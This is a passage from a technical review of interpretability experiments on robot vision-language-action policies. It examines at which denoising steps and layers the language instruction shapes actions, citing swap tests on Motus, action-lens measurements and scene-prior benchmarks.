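### Policies with one or two steps

Some robot policies need so few steps that "early" and "late" mean little. In a one-step policy the finished chunk is

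chunk = ε − v(ε, 1, ℓ)

A policy with only one denoising step chooses the object, shapes the path and adjusts the grasp in a single call, so language has all its influence at step 0, whatever the instruction is about. This follows from the design and is not evidence that language acts early in policies with more steps.

One-step policies can work very well. Luan and colleagues trained one-step versions of π0.5 and π0, and the π0 version's success rate on LIBERO was 10.5 percentage points higher than the ten-step original's 70.5 per cent. A network can therefore learn to use an instruction fully in a single call. But the retraining changed the weights, so this result doesn't show whether the original network used the instruction mostly in its first call.

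Running an ordinary policy with fewer steps and no retraining is more informative. Gong, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with π0.5 in *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation*, using ten tasks from each of two demanding simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo. Performance fell markedly as they removed steps, so on these tasks the later steps evidently did something that the first could not do alone. The success rates don't show whether the later steps helped choose the right object or only made the movement precise enough.

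In a two-step policy, a swap test can switch the instruction at only one point between the start and end of denoising, which is t = 0.3 in Wu and colleagues' schedule. To compare this with a ten-step policy over the same noise range, an experimenter would have to switch the ten-step run's instruction after seven steps, not after one.

### A policy that rereads the instruction at every step

In π0 and π0.5, the vision-language model finishes running before denoising starts, so its output can't depend on the actions being denoised. Gong and colleagues changed this in JADE, a policy they built from π0.5.

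At each denoising step, a fixed encoder compresses the current noisy chunk into eight lists of four numbers. The vision-language model reads these together with its stored features for the images and the instruction, and an extra set of attention layers passes the result to the action expert. The stored features stay the same, but the model's output now also depends on the partly formed movement, so the model could in principle detect at step 7 that the arm is heading for the wrong cup.

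JADE succeeded on 12.7 per cent of RoboDojo trials, compared with 6.9 per cent for π0.5. With only two denoising steps, it reached 9.7 per cent on RoboDojo and 66.0 per cent on RoboTwin, where π0.5 reached 57.3 per cent with ten steps. Another version varies the length of its steps, taking long ones when its corrections are stable, and makes between three and ten calls per chunk. An experimenter would therefore have to record the noise level at each swap, not just the step number.

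To find out whether the rereading itself helps, Gong and colleagues changed how one trained model computed the extra features. They tested each variant on ten RoboDojo tasks, using the same 100 scenarios per task.

| Extra features that the action expert receives | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Computed from the current chunk at every step | 15.0% |
| Left over from the previous step | 14.3% |
| Recomputed at every step, but always from the starting noise | 12.1% |
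| Computed once, from the starting noise | 11.9% |
| None | 11.1% |

At step 0 the current chunk is the starting noise, so the first, third and fourth variants begin with identical features, and the gap of about 3 points between the first variant and the other two must come from later steps. This is fairly direct evidence that information from the vision-language model can still affect success after the first call. With 1,000 trials per variant, the 3-point gap is probably real, but the difference between 15.0 and 14.3 per cent could easily be due to chance.

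Part of the gap may be an artefact, however. The model trained with features that always matched the current chunk, so using features from the starting noise departs further from its training conditions as denoising goes on. These features could lower the success rate by disrupting the action expert as well as by lacking useful information.

The extra features also combine the instruction with the camera images, so the late benefit could come entirely from comparing the movement with the scene, for example to line up a key with a lock, one of the ten tasks. JADE adds a path through which the instruction could affect late steps, but these results do not show that it does. JADE allows a sharper test than π0.5, because an experimenter could change the words the language model rereads while leaving the action expert's own stored features unchanged.

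## Swapping instructions step by step in the Motus model

Ji and colleagues changed the instruction partway through denoising in Motus, a world action model, and found that nearly all of the instruction's effect on the action chunk came from the first of 20 steps. They ran the test to justify a detail of their training method and report it only in an appendix. Still, it is more direct evidence about the timing of language than the robot experiments above, none of which changed the instruction during a denoising run.

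### The three streams of Motus

*Motus* (Bi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy with about 8 billion parameters and three parts. The video part is Wan 2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters. The understanding part gets its input from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, and the action part has about 640 million parameters. Each part has its own weights and its own stream of internal features, which it updates layer by layer. In every layer, the three streams exchange information through one shared attention operation.

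Ji and colleagues tested a version of Motus fine-tuned on RoboTwin's simulated two-arm tasks. It generates eight frames of future video and a chunk of 16 commands, which both start as noise and share the same noise level throughout denoising. Each command has 14 numbers, for six joints and a gripper on each arm, so the chunk has 224. The test used 20 denoising steps. If these are equal, step 0 takes the video and commands from t = 1 to t = 0.95. Bi and colleagues list ten steps as the usual setting, in which step 0 would cover the same noise range as steps 0 and 1 in this test.

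The instruction enters Motus in two places. The UMT5 text encoder turns it into features that the video stream receives through cross-attention in every layer. Qwen3-VL also processes the instruction, together with the camera image, and its output initializes the understanding stream. The action stream has no cross-attention to the words, so the instruction affects it only through these two streams. Between denoising steps, only the noisy video and the noisy action chunk can carry that effect forward.

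### Choosing instructions that change the movement

The team used 87 pairs of instructions for simulated scenes. The two instructions in each pair differed by one word and came with byte-identical images. They ran both instructions with the same eight blocks of starting noise, grouped the resulting chunks by behaviour, and tested whether the mix of behaviours depended on the instruction. After correction for the number of tests, the dependence was significant in six of the 87 pairs.

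This screen was strict, so some of the 81 rejected sets may have had a real effect. For example, if the chunks fell into two behaviours, and one occurred in seven of eight runs under one instruction but one of eight under the other, an exact test would give a p-value of about 0.010. With six of 87 sets passing, the correction required a value below about 0.007, so even this difference would have failed. In other rejected sets, 16 commands may have been too few for the movements in the two tasks to diverge.

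All six responsive sets involved either a choice of arm or a spatial reference. In one of Ji and colleagues' scenes, for example, two remote controls lie on either side of a microphone, and "left" or "right" in the instruction determines which one the robot should pick up. Each instruction in the six pairs served once as donor and once as receiver, with three blocks of noise for each direction, giving 36 test cases.

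### What happened at each step

In the step tests, Ji and colleagues recorded the outputs of the video stream's cross-attention layers in the donor's run and inserted them into the receiver's run at chosen steps, instead of swapping the words themselves. They moved the split between donor and receiver one step at a time on four cases, and three steps at a time on all 36.

| Steps with the donor's language | Cases | Average projection score |
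|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 4 | 0.95 |
| 1 to 19 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 2 to 19 | 4 | 0.00 |
| 0 to 2 | 36 | 1.00 |
| 3 to 19 | 36 | 0.02 |

When step 0 used the donor's language and the next 19 steps used the receiver's, the chunk still shifted almost all the way to the donor's movement. This rules out a policy in which the last instruction determines the movement, as happens in the two-target example when each instruction completely excludes the other target, because such a policy would have scored 0. It also rules out an equal contribution from every step, which would have scored about 0.05.

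The score of 0.95 does not show whether late language could also redirect the movement, so the late swaps tested this. The donor's language at steps 1 to 19 scored only 0.13, so a single step with the receiver's language largely prevented 19 steps with the donor's from redirecting the movement. When the donor's language began at step 2, it had no measurable effect.

Step 1 may therefore have had a small influence, but we can't conclude much about it from four cases. An average of 0.13 could come from a slight shift in all four, or from a shift halfway to the donor in one and none in the others.

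The late swaps failed to redirect the movement even though they supplied more than the donor's instruction. After step 0, the donor's cross-attention outputs also reflect its partly denoised video, which might have helped the swaps succeed.

Across all 36 cases in the coarser sweep, swapping the instruction at the first three steps produced the donor's movement, while swapping it at the remaining 17 had almost no effect. This makes it unlikely that the four cases were exceptional. But the coarser sweep can't separate the effect of step 0 from that of steps 1 and 2, so the evidence for step 0 comes mainly from the four cases.

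In another test, Ji and colleagues gave the receiver the donor's noisy video and chunk after step 0, in place of its own, and let it continue from step 1 with its own instruction. The score was 0.96, close to the 0.95 for swapping language at step 0, as expected if nothing else passes between steps. This test also addresses the concern that inserting recorded outputs into the layers might create unnatural internal states, because it only replaces one noisy video and chunk with another pair that the same model produced.

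With equal steps, the video and action chunk are still 95 per cent noise at the handover. A very small shift was therefore enough to determine the outcome, as the two-target calculation predicts for a large output.

### How the words reach the arms

Since the instruction enters through both UMT5 and Qwen3-VL, Ji and colleagues swapped the two inputs separately on four of the responsive pairs. Scores were between 0.998 and 1.003 when the receiver was given only the donor's UMT5 encoding, and between −0.003 and 0.053 when it was given only the donor's Qwen3-VL input. For these pairs, nearly all of the effect came through the text encoder and the video stream.

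Qwen3-VL's output did contain information about the instruction. Changing one word altered the understanding stream's features at image positions by 9 to 17 per cent. The action stream also directed 61 per cent of its attention to this stream, compared with the 33 per cent that an even spread over all tokens would give. A researcher who looked only at these figures would probably have misidentified the route by which the instruction affects the actions.

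The team then replaced the whole understanding stream with fixed features from an unrelated scene. On the three pairs they tested, the instruction's effect on the actions stayed at 98 to 101 per cent of its original size. The robot may still need the stream's usual features to find an object or grasp it well, even if they play no part in choosing between the two instructions.

The last part of the route was tested by inserting the donor's video stream into the receiver's run and letting the action stream recompute its own features. The score over the 36 cases was 0.998, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.01. So the instruction changes the video stream first, and the action stream picks up that change through the attention the two streams share.

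The result does not imply that Motus chooses an action by generating a video of the future. Bi and colleagues also ran Motus with the future video left as pure noise throughout, and its average success rate on RoboTwin fell only from 87.0 to 83.9 per cent. The video stream can evidently support the actions without producing a clear video. In this mode, only the 224 numbers of the action chunk can carry an instruction's effect from one step to the next. Repeating the swaps in this mode would show whether Motus still chooses the action at step 0 without a large video to carry the choice.

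### Strong attention with little effect

Ji and colleagues also tested which of Motus's 30 layers, numbered 0 to 29, are where the instruction has its effect. Within step 0, they inserted the donor's cross-attention output at one layer at a time in each of the 36 cases. The effect was concentrated in layers 1 to 10, and no later layer reached an average score of 0.05. The strongest single layer averaged no more than 0.24, so the full effect usually needed several layers together. In ten cases, though, one layer (2, 7 or 10) was enough.

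The video stream's attention to the instruction did not match this pattern. It was highest in layers 24 to 28, where swapping the language had a negligible effect. Layer 0 also gave the instruction more attention than layers 1 to 10, but its score never exceeded 0.027.

Measurements on OpenWAM, another world action model, are consistent with this. For each of 24 grasping instructions, Ji and colleagues compared the success rate with the attention to the words that distinguished the instruction from the alternatives. They tested the model before and after further training on scenes with several possible targets. Across the resulting 48 observations, the correlation was −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.21, so a weak relationship is still possible. The further training raised success from 11.1 to 47.8 per cent, while attention to the distinguishing words changed by less than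 1 per cent on a larger set of scenes.

The size of attention is therefore a poor measure of an instruction's influence, whether one compares layers or denoising steps. This weakens Balaji and colleagues' argument from attention maps, although the experiments that removed the prompt partway through generation also support their conclusion.

Attention size can mislead because it says nothing about what the attention adds to the stream. For each position in the video, cross-attention computes

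output = W·softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d)·V

The query Q comes from the video position, and the keys K and values V come from the text tokens. W is a learned matrix, and d is the length of each key. The softmax turns the match between Q and each key into a weight on the corresponding value, and these weights sum to 1.

Ji and colleagues swapped keys and values separately, at step 0 and in layers 1 to 10. Combining the donor's keys with the receiver's values scored 0.875 and switched the behaviour in 28 of 36 cases, while the reverse combination scored about zero and switched none. The two swaps disturbed the network's internal signal almost equally. Swapping only the values was ineffective even when they did it at every layer and every step.

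Most of the effect came from the key of a single token, the word that differs between the two prompts. Replacing only that key with the donor's gave a score of 0.844 and switched 27 cases. The 47 tokens before that word are the same in both prompts, although their encodings can differ because the encoder processes the whole sentence. Swapping their keys gave a score of 0.041, even though it changed the signal more.

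Suppose the receiver's instruction contains "left" and the donor's contains "right". If the key for "left" is replaced with the donor's key for "right", the policy mostly behaves as if the instruction contained "right", even though the token still carries the values for "left". This is possible because attention shares add up to one, so changing one token's key changes how much every other token contributes. In these cases the word seems to affect behavior mainly by changing how the existing values are mixed.

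When Patashnik and colleagues kept the original prompt's keys in an image generator and took the values from a new prompt, balls turned into pyramids. In Motus, however, changing the values could not change the choice of arm. The difference may come from the kind of choice, since an object's shape has to appear at a particular place in the picture.

In Motus, about three quarters of the change made by the donor's keys was the same at every position in the video. A uniform signal like this suits an instruction to use the left arm. It would be less useful for marking one of two cups, because the signal would have to differ between the cups' positions in the image.

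### A related test with two images

In another experiment on whether the state set up at step 0 persists, Ji and colleagues changed the image instead of the instruction. They used two versions of a scene with two cups, one nearly grey (colour saturation 0.08) and one with a saturation of 0.55. The instruction, "Pick up the red cup", and the starting noise were the same for both. Qwen3-VL received the donor's image in every run, so only the image given to the video stream differed.

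Partway through step 0, they replaced all three of the receiver's streams with the donor's, trying this at several points among the earliest layers. Each time, the velocities at step 0 became identical to the donor's, so the receiver entered step 1 with the donor's noisy video and chunk. It then completed the other 19 steps with its own image.

The unaltered receiver moved only its right arm in one of 16 runs. After the replacement, it did so in six of 16, with the same six blocks of noise for which the donor moved only its right arm. This run-by-run match is stronger evidence than the difference in totals, which could be due to chance. These figures cover only which arm moved, not whether the robot picked up the cup.

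The later steps had some effect. In three runs, the donor moved both arms but the altered receiver moved only the left one. The average difference between the altered runs and the donor's was 3 per cent of the size of the movement. If that average covers all 16 runs, these three differed by at most about 16 per cent on average, so the second arm's movement was probably slight. Even so, step 0 did not completely determine whether an arm moved, which is a basic feature of the action.

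This test supports the claim that a choice made in the first step can persist through later steps with contrary input. It doesn't show at which steps the instruction shapes the actions, because both runs used the same instruction.

### How much the Motus result can support

The 36 cases come from only six instruction pairs, with six cases each. Cases from the same pair share a scene and a pair of movements, so a confidence interval that treats all 36 as independent will be too narrow. All of them come from one trained copy of one model. The one-step sweep covers four cases.

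A finer sweep on all 36 would need little computing. As counted earlier, a complete swap test on a 20-step policy needs 20 × 21 = 420 network calls for each block of noise, covering both directions. Six pairs with three blocks each make 7,560 calls, the same as generating 378 ordinary chunks. thu-ml's *Motus* (2025), the model's code page, offers a version fine-tuned on RoboTwin for download, so other researchers could run the sweep without training a model.

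Selecting the responsive sets favours instructions that have a large effect on the chunk. Switching from the left arm to the right changes nearly every command, because a different arm moves. The two-target calculation predicts an early choice for such a pair and a later one for two cups side by side, unless the video determines the target first. None of the six sets tests the later choice, so the Motus result confirms early choice only where it was most likely.

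The words "left" and "right" might also be easier for the policy to use than the name of an object. Some spatial references identified an object by its position, but none of the responsive pairs changed an object's name or colour. The results therefore show that early steps determine the arm or the side, but not yet that they determine the object.

The timing may differ in other world action models because they handle language differently. In OpenWAM, the tokens for the current camera image draw only on that image and the text, so the network computes the same features for them at every denoising step, and these features are as available at late steps as at early ones. Ji and colleagues present the Motus test as a separate case study and do not claim that the same timing holds for the models they trained. They also did not compare their training method at step 0 with the same method at later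 steps.

The late steps may still be useful for control, even though the late swaps failed. *DIDO* (2026) tested a different world action model, whose video part takes four denoising steps, and varied only the step from which the action part took its video features. On LIBERO, success rose from 97.7 per cent with features from the first step to 98.4 per cent with features from the fourth. On LIBERO-Plus, which tests policies under changed conditions, it rose from 71.4 to 72.6 per cent. Later denoising thus added a little information useful for acting, but the test didn't vary the instruction, so it can't show whether any of that information came from the words.

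## Measurements in which the effect of language grows in later steps

In Motus, Ji and colleagues found that the instruction had nearly all its effect at step 0. In four other policies, the gap between runs with different instructions widens as denoising goes on. The gap would widen even if the later steps didn't use the instruction, so these measurements can't establish whether the instruction has most of its effect early in these policies too.

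### The layerwise action lens

Jiang and colleagues wanted to know whether changing an instruction's wording affects a policy's action predictions at all. They used a method they call the layerwise action lens, adapted from the logit lens, which reads a language model's provisional next word from its intermediate layers. The action lens gives a value, D, for every layer of every denoising step. D is the mean squared difference between two runs' chunks after one provisional update, and the published curves average it over all the chunks in a rollout. Training did not require the intermediate layers to produce sensible velocities, so Jiang and colleagues treat the lens's readings as diagnostic and not as forecasts of what the robot would do.

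| Policy | Denoising steps | Layers per step | Values compared per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 10 | 18 | 10 commands × 7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 4 | 32 | 16 commands × 7 |
| FastWAM | 10 | 30 | 32 commands × 7 |
| LingBot-VA | 10 | 30 | 16 commands × 7 |

LingBot-VA is a world action model that predicts future camera frames as well as actions. Each command has seven values, which describe how the gripper moves and rotates, and whether it is open.

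For each policy, the team recorded one successful rollout of a task where the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. At every point where the policy had computed a new chunk, they reran the calculation with the original instruction and with three kinds of changed instruction. The first kind named something absent from the scene, the second named a different visible object, and the third was an unrelated sentence built from a template, such as "The rusty lamp is resting next to the turtle". They kept everything else the same, including the stored history and the noise schedule, except that after step 0 each run continued from its own noisy chunk.

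In all four policies, the random sentence generally changed the predictions most, followed by the visible object and then the absent noun. These differences generally grew towards the later steps, though the pattern varied between layers and policies.

The difference between the two nouns suggests that the policies respond to whether a named object is in the scene. But the test used only one rollout per policy and one fixed wording for each kind of change, so the particular words may also have mattered. The random sentence names no new target but had the largest effect, which shows why D can't measure movement towards an object. When Jiang and colleagues named another visible object in full trials, the robot still went mostly to the original one under all four policies.

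### Why the gap widens even after an early choice

Both runs start from the same noise, so the first step, of length 1/10, separates them by only a tenth of the difference between their velocities. D is a squared distance, so it starts at a hundredth of the squared velocity difference. If the velocity difference then stays constant, the distance between the chunks grows by the same amount at each step, and D is 100 times as large after step 9 as after step 0.

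The two-target example shows that this growth reveals little about timing. It compares two exact policies, each with ten steps and m = 30. Each instruction leaves a 5 per cent probability on the other cup in the "early-choice" policy and none in the "last-word" policy. Each policy runs once with "red" and once with "green", from the same starting noise, which favours neither cup. The table gives D at the last layer as a percentage of its final value, and local sensitivity as a multiple of the distance between the two finished chunks.

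| Step | D, early-choice policy | D, last-word policy | Local sensitivity, early-choice policy | Local sensitivity, last-word policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 1% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 24% | 25% | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 49% | 49% | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 81% | 81% | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The two D columns are almost identical, although one policy uses language at the start of the process and the other at the end. In the early-choice policy, the words have practically no effect after step 0 (the zeros stand for values below a millionth), and the runs keep separating only because each is completing the movement it began. In the last-word policy, the words can still change the entire action at step 9.

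Predictions also sharpen as the noise falls, which makes D grow faster. Suppose weaker instructions gave the named cup a probability of only 60 per cent. At step 0, the network's predictions of the finished chunk would be close to the midpoint and 0.4μ apart. At step 1 they would be 1.97μ apart, almost the full distance of 2μ. Yet changing the words at step 1 while keeping the receiver's chunk the same would move the prediction by only 0.02μ. Nearly all the extra separation would come from the slight shift in the chunk at step 0. D after step 0 would be only 0.04 per cent of its final value.

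The curves for intermediate layers have the same problem. Even if a layer gave identical velocities for both instructions, D would still include the distance between the two chunks that entered the step. At step 9 in the example, such a layer would show 81 per cent of the final D without responding to the words.

### How to separate the explanations

At step 0 the chunks are identical, so D there depends only on the words. Dividing it by Δ² gives the mean squared difference that the first call implies between the finished chunks. This means multiplying D by 100 for ten equal steps, or by 16 for GR00T N1.7's four steps, if they are equal. If the result at the last layer is close to the final D, the first call had already produced a difference of about the full size. The data Jiang and colleagues recorded are enough for this check.

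The check can't distinguish the two policies in the table, though, because the first call implies most of the difference in both. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to measure local sensitivity at a shared chunk. For π0.5, this takes nine more calls for each chunk and changed instruction, because step 0 already provides one such comparison.

Swapping the instruction late tests more directly whether it can still change the movement. If the donor's instruction replaced the original from step 1 onward, the projection score would be 0 for the early-choice policy and 1 for the last-word policy. In Motus, the score was 0.13.

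Not all the changed instructions from the action lens would suit a swap. A random sentence is unsuitable because it contains no requested movement, so the score cannot measure progress towards one. An instruction that names another visible object is suitable only where the policy changes its target, which would exclude most of the trials in *Encoded but Not in Control*.

### Patching π0.5 and GR00T N1.7

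Wulff and Cangelosi avoided most of the problem of diverging runs by measuring the error in a single velocity prediction instead of following a whole denoising run. They sampled 10,000 control steps from about 101,000 in the demonstrations for LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks. They then changed the instruction in five ways:

- replacing a noun or verb with a synonym, such as "cup" for "mug"
- replacing it with a broader term, such as "container" for "basket"
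- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- replacing the nouns with objects absent from the scene, such as a trombone
- removing the instruction altogether.

For each change, they measured how much the policy's internal state at each layer of the action expert contributed to the velocity error. They surveyed the layers with attribution patching, which estimates this contribution from gradients, and then checked selected layers with activation patching.

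Reversing a direction had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models, especially in layer 1 of π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T N1.7. π0.5 was somewhat more sensitive to changed verbs than to changed nouns, while GR00T N1.7 was more sensitive to nouns. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym or a broader term. This fits the small effect of absent nouns in the action lens.

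The gradient estimates were unreliable only for π0.5, where they failed most clearly on directional words. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimated effects were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. Excluding the directional changes raised the rank correlation between the two methods from 0.097 to 0.251, which is still weak. The detailed layer pattern for π0.5 is therefore uncertain where it relies on gradients alone, although activation patching also found strong effects in the early layers.

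The signs of the effects are also hard to interpret, so their sizes are a safer guide. By the paper's formula, a negative effect means that restoring the original state reduced the error, as expected if the changed wording had made the prediction worse. But Wulff and Cangelosi explain negative effects in the last layers by suggesting that the changed wording sometimes improved the prediction.

Even the size of the error does not show whether the policy followed the new wording. If "left" is changed to "right" and the policy correctly switches plates, its error against the original demonstration rises, just as it would if the new wording made the policy act incorrectly.

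### What averaging over noise levels hides

Wulff and Cangelosi do not split any of their results by noise level. Their training objective draws t evenly between 0 and 1, but they do not state which noise levels they used in the patching tests.

Averaging the squared change in velocity over noise levels can make very different policies look the same, because a change in the implied finished chunk changes the velocity by 1/t times as much. Suppose the instruction shifts one policy's implied chunk by one unit, only at t = 1, and another's by a tenth of a unit, only at t = 0.1. Both shifts change the velocity by one unit, so the squared change averaged over ten noise levels from 1 to 0.1 is 0.1 for both policies. Yet the instruction might determine which object the first policy picks up and only slightly adjust the second policy's grasp.

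The average could also combine layer patterns that differ between noise levels. In π0.5, the effects were concentrated in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. Perhaps the early layers use the instruction at high noise and the later ones at low noise, or all of them use it at every level. Effects with opposite signs at different noise levels could cancel out in the average.

The flow-matching error compares two velocities at one noisy chunk, so if the original and changed instructions were tested on the same chunk, comparing their errors is already a form of local sensitivity test. With little extra work, the 10,000 samples could be sorted by t to show how the effect changes with the noise level. Multiplying the squared errors by t² would then express them as errors in the finished chunk.

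The same conversion may explain two apparently conflicting accounts of which steps are hardest. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robot competition, reports that the developers of π0 and π0.5 considered the first denoising steps harder than the rest. In *StairVLA*, Yuan, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured the velocity error of a similar policy on 256 LIBERO samples and found that it rose sharply near the end of denoising. Both accounts can be right because the guess at the finished chunk can be worst at high noise even when the velocity error is largest at low noise.

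### Stage-by-stage evidence from StairVLA

Yuan and colleagues propose that the early stages of denoising combine the instruction with the camera images to form a rough movement, and that the later stages rely more on the images. This is the closest to a step-by-step account of language in policies that generate only actions, and it describes the opposite trend to the action lens curves, in which the effect of language grows in later steps.

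Part of Yuan and colleagues' evidence comes from a version of π0, in which the action expert's attention shifted from the instruction towards the images as denoising went on. They analysed 16 observation-instruction pairs and divided denoising into 100 stages, although the policy normally takes four steps. They present the result as a diagnostic and not as proof of cause. That caution is justified, since attention was a poor guide to the instruction's effect in Motus.

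They also hid the camera image from the policy at different noise levels. This increased the velocity error more at later stages, though the effect shrank near the end. Some of the rise may again come from the factor of 1/t. The test shows when the policy relies on the image, but its reliance on the instruction could change differently across the steps.

Their most relevant test uses the robot system they built on this idea. A large policy partly denoises a chunk of 32 commands, and a small network called a refiner then finishes it five commands at a time, using the latest camera image. The refiner normally receives the large model's output for the images and the instruction compressed into eight tokens. Yuan and colleagues compared this refiner with one that also received all the instruction tokens, and varied the noise level at which the refiner took over.

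The extra instruction tokens helped when the refiner took over at higher noise levels, but they did not raise its best success rate. That rate came from a handover at about t = 0.03, when the action chunk was almost fully denoised. This suggests that a nearly clean chunk, unlike a noisier one, already contains most of the information the refiner uses from the instruction.

This result is some evidence against the strictest version of early choice, in which the partly denoised chunk makes further language unnecessary after the first step. But it comes from a separate network that had to learn to continue another policy's denoising and was trained only on noise levels of t = 0.2 and below. Both versions of the refiner also received the eight compressed tokens, which can carry information about the instruction. The comparison therefore shows when more detailed language helps this refiner, but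 it doesn't show when the instruction determines the movement in an ordinary policy.

### No full swap curve for action-only policies

The largest intervention study of these models does not settle the timing either. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran more than 420,000 robot trials with five VLAs and one policy that takes no instructions. Their main experiments vary the layer, the part of the network, the prompt and the task, but not the denoising step. One of their prompt tests switches the instruction during the robot's attempt at the task, but between action chunks rather than between denoising steps.

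In the study's best-known result, the internal states of π0.5's action expert were recorded during one task and inserted during another. The arm then followed the recorded task's movement in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 trials. The insertion replaced the states for all 50 commands in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (layers 16 and 17, counting from 0). By then the network has almost finished computing the velocity, so the insertion largely replaces the policy's output, and the test cannot show when the instruction contributed to that output.

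Another experiment by Grant, Zhao and Wang would be a better starting point. They replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited the internal states of its vision-language part at the filler words' positions. When they added a single direction, calculated from runs with the true instruction, at one layer, the robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 trials. It did so in 12 trials with filler alone, 6 with a random direction of the same size, and 139 with the true instruction.

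The edit changes the stored features that all ten denoising steps use. An experimenter could save the edited and unedited features and switch between them at different steps to see when a simple signal for the task has its effect. However, Grant, Zhao and Wang tested the edit only where no other instruction competed with it.

We found no published swap curve that covers every denoising step for π0, π0.5, GR00T or any other policy that generates only actions, nor for FastWAM or LingBot-VA. The compute required does not explain this gap, since the full test takes 110 calls for a ten-step policy and only 20 for GR00T N1.7, which uses four steps.

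## When the scene, not the instruction, chooses the object

Swap tests need two runs that end in different movements, which many policies rarely produce. Jiang and colleagues changed instructions to name another object that was visible, within reach and familiar from training, without changing the scene. On LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks in which the arm puts a grocery item in a basket, 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials still went to the original object, depending on the policy. The share that went to the newly named object ranged from 0.5 per cent for FastWAM to 13.0 per cent for π0.5. On a real arm, π0.5 tried for the new object in 10.8 per cent of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2 per cent.

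The policies had the necessary skill, since they completed the original task in 69.5 to 95.0 per cent of the simulated trials. They were following a scene prior, which is the behaviour a policy has learned to associate with a scene regardless of the instruction.

### Weak language can look like late language

Suppose we add a scene prior to the two-target example, with demonstrations that have made the green cup 99 times as likely as the red one. The word "red" multiplies the odds of the red cup by 5, and "green" divides them by 5. The policy then goes to the red cup in 4.8 per cent of runs when the user asks for it, and in 0.2 per cent when the user asks for the green one.

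At step 0, changing the instruction moves the network's prediction of the finished chunk by only 4.6 per cent of the distance between the cups. After that, the chunk usually moves toward the green cup, which makes the red one less likely and reduces the instruction's effect further. A graph of the instruction's influence against denoising step would be almost flat and close to zero. An experimenter who expected a peak at step 0 might conclude that language acts late, or equally at every step, when it has little effect at any step.

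The projection score is unreliable when the two chunks barely differ, so counting the runs that end at the newly named object is more useful. The table gives this count for four idealised policies. Two of them respond to a new instruction in only 13 per cent of runs, the same rate as π0.5.

| Policy | New instruction at step 0 only | At steps 1 to 9 only | At all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong language, early | 100% | 0% | 100% |
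| Strong language, late | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Weak language, early | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Weak language, late | 0% | 13% | 13% |

The last column shows how strongly language affects the robot's actions, and the other two show when. With 20 runs per test, 13 per cent is fewer than three runs, so the timing would be very hard to measure in a policy where language has only a weak effect.

The network may still contain the new name even when the effect is weak. Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal features) and recovered the name almost perfectly from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. But these probes read the features of the instruction tokens themselves, where one would expect to find the name.

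Ji and colleagues ran a harder test on OpenWAM, using probes to classify whether an image patch's features came from the named object or another candidate. Accuracy averaged 51.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for chance. After OpenWAM was trained further on demonstrations that paired identical scenes with different targets, accuracy rose to 77.5 per cent. The original OpenWAM therefore linked the object's name only weakly to its location in the image.

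### Where the scene prior comes from

The strength of the scene prior depends on the training data. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success on the longer LIBERO tasks fell only from 92.4 to 78.6 per cent, but on LIBERO-Goal it fell from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent. All the LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy needs the instruction to distinguish them, whereas in the other sets the scene is often enough to identify the task.

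*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced LIBERO-CF, a benchmark for this problem. Its 50 tasks pair familiar LIBERO layouts with new but feasible instructions. π0.5 touched the newly named object in 30.8 per cent of trials and completed the new task in 13.2 per cent. In 60.9 per cent, it completed the scene's original training task instead.

Removing the original task's object from the scenes of 15 of these tasks doubled the average success rate across three policies, from 20 to 40 per cent, with the same instructions. At least some of the failures therefore occurred because the policies acted on the familiar object, not because they could not carry out the new task.

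However, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that changing the instruction usually redirected π0.5, but to the wrong place. They named a different object in five LIBERO-Object scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. In 157 of 200 trials, it closed where the newly named object had been during training. It closed at the original task's location in 36 trials and on the named object in only two.

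This conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' result that π0.5 mostly kept going to the original object. The layout of LIBERO-Object may explain part of the difference, because the requested object is always in one of two places in its demonstrations. If the old and new objects were in the same place during training, a policy that has learned to match names to places will grasp the original object and appear to ignore the instruction. Zhang and colleagues' test separated the two places. The two teams may also have used differently trained versions of π0.5.

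In a swap test, a policy that recalls places from names responds strongly to language, so an experimenter could measure when the words redirect it. But the result would show when the instruction selects a familiar movement, not necessarily when the policy finds the named object in the image.

### Competing signals in the image features

Ji and colleagues explain the scene prior as a competition between two signals in the features of the image patches. Suppose the scene favours the green cup. Write v_red and v_green for the appearance of the two cups, P for a signal attached to the cup that the scene favours, and I for a signal attached to the cup that the instruction names. The features are then

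| | Red cup's patches | Green cup's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction says "red" | v_red + I | v_green + P |
| Instruction says "green" | v_red | v_green + P + I |

Subtracting the green cup's features from the red cup's gives one difference for each instruction:

Δ_red = (v_red − v_green) − P + I

Δ_green = (v_red − v_green) − P − I

Half the difference between these two lines is I. Their average is U = (v_red − v_green) − P, which doesn't depend on the instruction. This comparison can't separate P from the cups' appearance, because the scene favours the green cup under both instructions.

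The algebra is exact for any pair of runs, but interpreting it requires assuming that the instruction adds the same signal to whichever object it names. At layer 8 of OpenWAM, in scenes held out of the later training, the average I had a length of 3.4 and the average U had a length of 26.1.

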